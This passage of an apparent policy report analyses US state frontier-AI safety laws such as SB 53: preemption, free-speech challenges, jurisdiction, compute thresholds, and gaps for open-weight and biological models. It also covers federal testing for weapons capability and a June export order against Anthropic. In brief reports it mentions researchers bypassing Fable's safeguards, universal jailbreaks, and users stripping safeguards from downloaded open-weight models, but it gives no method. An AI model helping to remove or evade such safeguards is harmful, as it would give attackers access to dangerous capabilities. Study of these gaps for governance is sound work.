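The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes, and treaties superior to state law. An executive order, which tells federal officials how to use powers they already have, is not among them. President George W. Bush told Texas courts to comply with an international ruling about a Mexican citizen on death row, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a president's instruction could not override Texas law without authority from Congress.

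Executive Order 14365 therefore left SB 53 in force. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's task force is trying to override state laws through lawsuits, as Congress did by statute for airlines. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the memo creating the task force directs it to sue states whose AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful, though a judge would still have to agree that a law is invalid on one of those grounds.

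The Justice Department might not be the right party to bring some dormant Commerce Clause suits. Private companies bring nearly all such cases because they are the ones that lose money, according to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The essay argues that courts should refuse to hear many of these claims from the department, because they would let the president take over a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. No court has ruled on this argument in a case about AI.

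A federal agency's rule can displace state law only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications networks, and its authority does not obviously extend to what AI developers must disclose about weapons risk.

The executive order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law displaces state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers if it requires the company's model to give less accurate answers. The FTC's proposed policy statement applies this theory to algorithmic discrimination, in which AI systems make decisions that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported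 in July that the proposal mentioned Colorado's ban on such discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

A policy statement explains how an agency interprets a statute, and courts can disagree. Even if the FTC were right about Colorado, its theory would hardly apply to SB 53, which does not require a model to change any answer. A model's open refusal to help with a biological weapon is also not deceptive.

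Congress could settle this question by statute, though some scholars think its power has limits too. Hung argues that the proposed 2025 moratorium seemed to strain the Constitution because it would have displaced state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule. That argument is difficult to defend because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also displaced state rules without replacing them.

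### When a disclosure rule compels speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the company must say. The most lenient standard, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a state require a company to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Under "intermediate scrutiny", which courts apply to most rules on commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest. "Strict scrutiny" requires a compelling interest and a law that restricts speech no more than necessary, and few laws survive it.

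A First Amendment challenge is probably the most serious threat to SB 53. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of two California laws on online platforms. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Perault and Ramaswamy cite such rulings as a warning to states that want to make AI companies write about safety.

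The most useful guide is a newer case. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261, in a later stage of the case in which Judge Wright had rejected the preemption claim. The court had to decide only whether the business groups were likely to win on their free speech claims. It treated three kinds of disclosure differently:

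| What companies had to disclose | How the court treated it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Commercial speech, intermediate scrutiny | Valid |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Noncommercial speech, strict scrutiny | Invalid |
| Financial risks from climate change and plans to reduce them | Noncommercial speech, strict scrutiny | Invalid |

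The court compared a company's own emissions figures to product warnings for investors, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court stressed that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's views. The risk reports were different because companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

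The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires will usually contain both kinds of disclosure. For example, "In our trial, beginners with the model completed twice as many steps as beginners without it" is a fact about the company's own product, while "We consider the risk of a catastrophic attack acceptable" is a prediction and a value judgment.

A challenger would say that SB 53 resembles the climate risk law because people disagree sharply about whether AI will cause catastrophes, and because the harm would come from unknown attackers, over whom a developer has even less control than a manufacturer has over its suppliers. California would reply that the developer chooses its own thresholds and need not say that AI is dangerous. It could add that a report on what a model can do is much closer to an ordinary product warning than a report on carbon emissions is.

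California seems to have the better argument on test results, safeguards and incident reports. The required predictions about catastrophic risk are more vulnerable. A court that agreed might strike down only the predictions, but it would then have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without them. The Ninth Circuit sent that question back to the lower court for SB 253, even though that statute says its other provisions should survive if one is struck down (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026).

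The outcome could also depend on evidence that the law works. In upholding the rule on companies' own emissions, the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It found no comparable evidence for reporting on suppliers' and customers' emissions. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are so rare that California cannot show that safety frameworks have prevented any, so it would have to rely on more modest evidence, such as changes in how companies test and protect their models.

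The court also said that California could regulate emissions directly to reduce them. The same reasoning would favour an AI law like SB 1047, which would have banned some dangerous releases, over SB 53, a milder disclosure law of the kind some companies prefer.

*Sanchez* may be overturned. One of the three judges would have blocked SB 253 entirely, and WilmerHale considers further review likely. The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether the lenient *Zauderer* standard applied to the emissions figures, so its ruling gives little guidance on which standard would govern a developer's test results.

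### What the lawsuits have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on any of the three frontier laws. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force, and the largest developers have had little reason to challenge rules they publicly support. The existing cases concern other AI laws, and courts have decided most on procedural grounds.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law would force it to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's views on fairness, and that the law reached any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). The Justice Department joined two weeks later with a separate claim that Colorado violated the guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended discrimination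 while permitting some discrimination that promotes diversity (CNA, *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). The equal protection argument does not apply to a law on weapons risk.

Both sides had asked for the April order that paused enforcement of Colorado's law, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have encouraged that change, but it established no rule that would help xAI against California.

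xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed to sue (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free speech claim was likely to succeed, and xAI has appealed. A developer that now asked a court for an emergency order against SB 53, after complying for eleven months, could face the same objection about delay.

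The case closest to SB 53 is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of the data used to train their models. A district judge refused to block the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California argued on appeal that the law serves an important interest in transparency. At the hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that they cited the court's recent decisions on disclosure laws for drug prices and climate change.

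*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. A ruling for California would help SB 53, but perhaps not with its hardest problem, because a catastrophic risk assessment involves predictions as well as facts about the past, such as the contents of a dataset.

### If the developer has no customers in California

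Now suppose the Texas developer sells nothing in California and refuses anyone who tries to buy access from there. It still fits SB 53's definition because it has trained a large enough model and has enough revenue. But California would probably lose at the first step, because the lawsuit couldn't relate to any business the company has done in the state.

California would also face the territorial limit that survived *Ross*. MLex's *California pay-for-delay law improperly extends beyond state, US judge rules* (2025) reports a close parallel, in which a federal judge held that California could not regulate settlements between drug companies when the parties, the agreement and the drug sales all had no connection with the state. A court might avoid the constitutional question by reading SB 53 narrowly, because California's courts presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct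 outside the state unless it says so.

The table compares the likely results for SB 53's main duties. Neither version of the company has staff in California.

| Duty | With California customers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably valid, with some doubt about required predictions | Probably out of reach |
| Publish a report with each new model | Test results probably valid, risk assessments less certain | Probably out of reach |
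| Report critical safety incidents | Probably valid | Probably out of reach |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Uncertain for a model that stays in Texas | Almost certainly out of reach |
| Protect whistleblowers | Doubtful for employees who work in Texas | Almost certainly out of reach |

The harder cases lie between these two. A Nevada company might build an app on the Texas model and sell it to Californians. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a case against an English manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had sold through an independent American distributor and had not sought customers in New Jersey. The Texas developer could make the same argument, but it would be less convincing if the developer knew about the Californian users and earned money each time one of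 them asked a question.

An attack in California might not change the result. Suppose someone in Texas used the model to help make a biological weapon and released the weapon in Los Angeles. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that injury to a state's residents does not by itself give that state's courts power over an out-of-state defendant. The defendant must have created some connection with the state. California could prosecute the attacker, but probably could not penalise the developer for failing to publish a framework or report the incident. Texas courts would have power over the developer, but Texas has no frontier safety law for them to apply.

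## Which AI models escape a state law

Even if the courts upheld every part of SB 53, its thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue would exempt many capable models from most or all of its duties. New York's and Illinois's laws have similar gaps. Some of the models that escape come from foreign companies, some from American companies below a threshold, and some from biologists who build specialised tools. People have already downloaded others to their own computers, where no developer can supervise them.

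### How the threshold works

Companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

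The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold in the state laws. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the largest version, V4-Pro. The same formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold.

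The Chinese company Moonshot released a larger open-weight model, K3, in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of training text is around 300 trillion tokens, so K3 probably stayed well below the threshold.

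The table adds estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch describes those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Weights | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
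| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Open | 2.1 × 10^25, if it used as many tokens as V4-Pro | 21% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% |

The formula leaves out the further training that developers do after a model has learned from text. SB 53 counts that training, but DeepSeek would have had to use more than nine times as much computing on it as on V4-Pro's original training to cross the threshold.

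The last column is a poor measure of what a model can do. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 got 148 and Grok 4 got 147, a difference well within the margin of error. If Epoch's estimates are right, xAI used about 86 times as much computing for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. SB 53 would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

Caputo explains that thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's ability comes mainly from the scale of its first round of training. But companies also improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer, and a training threshold does not count that computing. When Caputo wrote in early 2025, some researchers thought that scaling up the first round had stopped producing better models. It has continued to produce them since, but the criticism of thresholds does not depend on whether it does.

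Training also requires less compute as methods improve. Moonshot says it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as the model before it. After an improvement of that size, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train takes 4 × 10^25, and a fixed threshold no longer covers it.

A legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25, the level the EU uses. That would probably cover K3, but V4-Pro would still fall 3 percent below it, not counting any later training. A threshold of 10^24 would cover every model in the table, along with many that pose no danger. A law could instead cover models of any size that do well enough on a test of dangerous knowledge, but then somebody would have to test small developers' models to find out which ones the law covers.

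### Companies below a threshold

The revenue test excludes companies that are large by other measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million and that investors valued the company at more than $20 billion. Even if Moonshot's next model took more than 10^26 operations to train, it would need no safety framework and face no fines under SB 53.

Large developers can also release models that the law does not cover. Training gpt-oss-120b took a twentieth of the computing power set as the law's threshold. OpenAI would therefore not have to publish a transparency report for it, even though anyone can download the model and nobody can recall the copies.

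Companies that build on someone else's model usually escape the law as well. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, based its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Even if SB 53 counts Moonshot's computing toward Anysphere's total, Anysphere would have to use another 16 times as much computing as Moonshot did to reach the threshold. Few companies would do that much further training on a finished model.

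### Developers abroad

Americans use foreign models heavily. According to Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites the report's figure that 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, which routes them to different models, went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. Price is a large part of their appeal because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

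The report makes 12 recommendations and would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures address spying, sabotage and dependence on China, but they would do almost nothing about weapons, because a person who wants help with a pathogen could still use a Chinese model outside those settings. Uren finds even the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy".

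A state has little leverage over a company in Beijing. Selling to Californians might well give a California court jurisdiction over the company, but courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments, so California could count on collecting only from any assets the company had in the United States. The federal government has more options, including import restrictions and sanctions.

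A state has some leverage over the American companies that run Chinese models for paying customers. Epoch tested several of these models through two hosts, Fireworks and Together, both based in California. A state could require hosts to filter dangerous biological requests regardless of who trained the model. SB 53 does not, and adding this requirement would be more useful than lowering the threshold, since hosts can see what their customers ask and cut them off. The requirement would push a determined attacker towards running a private copy, which takes more money and skill.

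Federal testing also has a gap. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects that the administration's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, American as well as Chinese. These models seem to need review more than closed ones, because nobody can fix them after release. The government can also test them without anyone's permission once they are public. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented chips, and a state with the necessary staff could do the same.

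### Copies that people have already downloaded

A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, improve a filter or withdraw the model. It gives up these options when it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats an open-weight release as irreversible, which makes everything a developer does beforehand more important.

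Developers can train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but after release users can retrain them to comply or remove the software that blocks an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds this much easier than defeating the safeguards on closed models. It adds that many users lack the skill or desire to do it, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

Closed models are also vulnerable. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a general way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some were far more robust than others. But a closed model's developer can fix a weakness once someone finds it. The institute reports more limited progress in protecting open-weight models.

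*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, suggests keeping the most dangerous abilities out of every model and offering some others only to researchers who have verified their identity. An open-weight developer can leave abilities out before releasing a model, but it cannot check users' identities afterwards.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Strict safeguards on closed models also give some scientists a reason to want open ones. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out that Anthropic's Fable hands even simple biology questions to a less powerful model. A biologist doing ordinary work may prefer a Chinese model that answers such questions.

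No law on developers can recover a copy of a model that someone already has. A state could make it a crime to remove a model's safeguards, but police would rarely find out when someone did it on a private computer.

### Specialised biological models

Some AI models work with genes or proteins instead of conversation. SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which it defines as models with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible uses. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside that definition, however much computing power was used to train it.

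Most also fall far below the computing threshold. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, released Evo 2, an open-weight model with 40 billion parameters that it had trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

One of the largest biological models of its time was about 45 times below the threshold. A university group that builds a smaller one has little or no revenue, so it would not meet the revenue test either.

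The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data as a precaution. No state law required it to do so, and none would have required it to disclose a decision to include them. The precaution may not last, because others can train a published model further. Chan and colleagues recommend that developers test biological models for misuse before release, including after hostile retraining.

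They also describe how a developer could use a "zero-knowledge proof" to show that a private model achieved a certain result on a safety test without revealing its weights or training data. These proofs still take a lot of computation for large biological models. A proof establishes only the model's score on a particular test, not that the model has no dangerous abilities, and it no longer applies once someone alters the model.

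These tools mostly help people who already know a lot of biology and want to create something new, since the user has to judge a design and then make it in a laboratory. They are less useful to a beginner who wants to copy something known. That may change if a general-purpose AI agent can run the biological tool and explain the results to a less skilled user. A law that applies only to the agent's developer would then not cover the developer of the biological tool.

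A legislature could regulate biological models by what they do or what data they were trained on, rather than by their size. The definition would need to be narrow, because the same kinds of tools help researchers design drugs and vaccines, and most of the people who build them are academics without a compliance department.

### Five cases

The table applies current state law, the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, and international rules to five developers and users. Both laboratories in the table are large developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

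| | State law | Federal law | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian laboratory | Applies in full | The bill would apply and add a licensed verifier and emergency orders | EU rules apply if it offers the model in Europe |
| Texan laboratory | Applies if it has customers in California, probably not otherwise | The bill would apply wherever its customers are | EU rules apply if it offers the model in Europe |
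| Chinese open-weight developer | Does not apply to a model below 10^26 operations | The bill has the same threshold, but other federal powers can limit American use of the model | EU rules apply above 10^25 operations if it offers the model in Europe; a US–China agreement could go further |
| Small biology team | Does not apply | The bill would not apply | EU rules on general-purpose models do not apply; the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons, not tools |
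| Person running a downloaded copy | Only criminal law applies | Only criminal law applies | Governments must outlaw biological and chemical weapons, but nobody monitors private computers |

The FRONTIER Act would clearly close only one of these gaps, the one that exempts a Texas laboratory with no Californian customers. Its spending test would also cover some companies with small revenues. But the Act would keep the 10^26 threshold, so it would still exclude the strongest Chinese models and nearly all biological models.

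Congress could go further than the bill by covering models based on their abilities, putting duties on every American host, and requiring safety tests for the riskiest biological models that American laboratories build. A state could do some of this within its borders, but universities across the country develop biological models, so the case for a federal rule is stronger for these models than for the largest chatbots, which a handful of companies build.

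Only an agreement with other governments, above all China's, could make foreign developers test their models for weapons risk before publishing the weights. The EU's rules may already push some of them to do so, but a developer that does not care about European customers can ignore the rules. Even an agreement would only narrow this gap, because a single government's refusal would leave a source of unsafeguarded models.

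No government's rules for developers would restrict a person who has a downloaded copy of a model. The remaining protection would have to come from controls on materials, police and intelligence work, and the difficulty of laboratory work.

### How much time a state rule buys

Defenders of state law can accept all of this and still think SB 53 is worth having. A few American companies make the most capable models, and state law covers those companies. If a new dangerous ability appears first in a closed model with good safeguards, it will take a while to reach models without safeguards, and governments can use that time to prepare.

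Epoch finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro model is three to six months behind in reasoning, but CAISI tested V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 sets of tests, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Models can learn the answers to public tests in training, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate for general ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that the model is about six months behind.

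The delay may be shorter in biology. V4-Pro scored far below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's test of abstract reasoning (46 percent against 79), but came closer on graduate-level science questions (90 against 96) and a harder set of scientific problems (74 against 79). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested how well gpt-oss-120b resisted tampering in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models of the time did about as well, so the delay on that one test was close to zero.

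That result is more than a year old, and closed models have improved since. Newer public evidence is hard to find. CAISI's report on V4-Pro includes no test of weapons-related biology, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay for hacking at six to seven months. Comparable figures for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks would be even more useful, given Amazon's result on radiological planning.

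OpenAI first treated a product as able to give beginners meaningful help with biological threats in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months, they reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026, and any time a state law could have gained has already run out. However, OpenAI made that judgment as a precaution, and companies disagree. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Google placed its February 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, below the company's critical level for CBRN weapons. If Google's stricter reading is right, open-weight models may not be dangerous yet. In July, after using K3 for a week, Semafor's columnist thought they were not.

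The calculation is more encouraging for abilities that no public model clearly has yet, such as replacing the rare expert who could develop a new weapon. If a closed model gained that ability this month, open-weight models would follow between April and October 2027. State law would at least cover the first model with that ability, and it would keep covering the newest abilities as long as American companies stayed ahead.

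A delay of four to ten months is too short for another laboratory trial like Active Site's, and in Illinois it might pass between yearly audits. The federal government could try to lengthen it. According to the House report, Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own on them, a practice called distillation. Tighter checks on customers, which state law does not require, would make distillation harder.

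Governments also have to know when a model first provides serious uplift, but SB 53 probably does not require a company to report this before release. If the company keeps the model for internal use, outsiders may not learn of the ability until an open-weight developer has matched it.

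## Who can test models for weapons capability and enforce the rules

To find out before a model's release whether it could help someone make a weapon, officials usually have to test it themselves or obtain the developer's records. The federal government is much better equipped to test because it has weapons laboratories, specialists with security clearances and agreements with the largest developers, but no federal law obliges developers to act on the results. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but it has no independent access to the secrets that the most sensitive tests require.

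### Why some tests need secrets

A tester has to know the right answer to grade a model's response, and for nuclear weapons that answer is often secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about how to design or make these weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it. A company's physicist without a clearance therefore cannot lawfully look up whether a model's advice on building a warhead is correct, the way a company's biologist can check its advice on growing cells.

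The questions are sensitive too, because a good one reveals which problems weapon designers find hard. Typing them into a commercial chatbot would put secrets on the company's servers, so testers need a copy of the model on a classified network. The company may get back only a summary of the results, leaving its engineers to fix a weakness without being allowed to read the details.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains America's nuclear weapons, has found a way to let Anthropic build a safeguard without learning the secrets behind it. The two began testing Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. The agency then drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's staff. They used the list to develop a classifier, a smaller AI system that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects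 such as nuclear power and medicine. In early tests in 2025, it sorted about 96 percent of a set of artificial conversations correctly. Real attackers may phrase things differently, so this figure is not a detection rate for real misuse.

Secrecy matters less in biology and chemistry than it does for nuclear weapons. Journals and university laboratories hold much of the relevant knowledge, so SecureBio and the AI companies could build demanding tests with outside specialists. The classified part includes what past weapons programmes learned and what intelligence services know about the groups now trying to get such weapons. A state that hired virologists from its own universities could still test a model's biological knowledge fairly well, but it could do very little to test what a model knows about nuclear weapons.

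California's governor cannot order Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test a model, because the laboratory works for the Department of Energy. Livermore is one of the three national laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons. It is in California, and the University of California helps run it.

### What CAISI does with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has agreements with five developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under its earlier name, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the office has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta and Amazon, which also train large models, were not among the five.

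The new agreements let the government test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Those versions are very valuable for weapons testing. If a tester puts 100 dangerous questions to the public version of a model and it refuses 98, the result gives some evidence of how well the safeguards work, but hardly any of what a person could learn after getting past them or stealing the weights.

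CAISI is part of a standards institute and has no weapons laboratory, so it has to rely on outside experts. In November 2024, it set up a task force with the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and others. Although CAISI has the agreement with a developer, it may depend on specialists in another department to judge the model's answers.

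President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns hacking, so it adds little to testing for weapons capability. It directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

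The order doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements. The order also states that its testing section does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The 30-day access period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial with beginners.

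### What a state can learn on its own

A state can buy access to a public model like any other customer, and it can download an open-weight model and test it without safeguards. It can also read what developers publish. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. California may therefore learn that CAISI tested a model but not much about the result, especially if the company redacts details to protect national security.

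Federal officials have no general duty to tell states what they find. The June order provides for sharing its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention sharing them with states, although it offers state and local authorities help with cyber defence. A state also cannot force federal officials to disclose their findings. In *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a federal official could refuse to hand over subpoenaed records when the department's rules forbade it, and state courts generally cannot compel federal employees to testify. A Freedom of Information Act request would probably fail too, because the act exempts classified material and trade secrets.

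The federal government could share more with states. It already gives some state officials security clearances to receive terrorism intelligence, and it could use the same channel to warn them about a model. However, a state prosecutor could not simply present a classified warning in court. For enforcement, a short unclassified finding that a model had exceeded the developer's own published threshold would be more useful than the full classified report. California could compare that finding with what the developer had told the public.

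### The export order against Anthropic

The federal order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use in June is the clearest example of a power that only the federal government has. The two products share one model. Anthropic had released Fable, which has strong safeguards, to the public on June 9, and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of cyber defence partners.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter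 arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

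The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests. According to DW, the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

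Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and thought both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government withdrew a model used by many people over a weakness that its own testers would not have considered serious. If CAISI had looked more closely before the letter went out, the withdrawal might have been prevented.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The order also treated online access to a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally was not. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada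 sued to overturn the order.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria the department had used. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the statute requires and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

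An order about weapons of mass destruction might be easier to defend legally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the 2018 export control law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing such weapons. The department has used this power fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. If testers found that a model gave serious help with a nerve agent, the department could probably make a better case for restricting that model than it made for restricting Fable.

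But export controls are badly suited to the threat of a domestic attacker because they restrict what goes abroad or to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. A company that checked passports could have complied with the same order and left the model available to every American, including one who wanted to make a weapon.

The government can also limit a model's release without issuing an order. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN on June 30 that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. The article quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A company is presumably more likely to agree to such a request when a competitor has just had its best models taken offline.

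### California's suit against OpenAI

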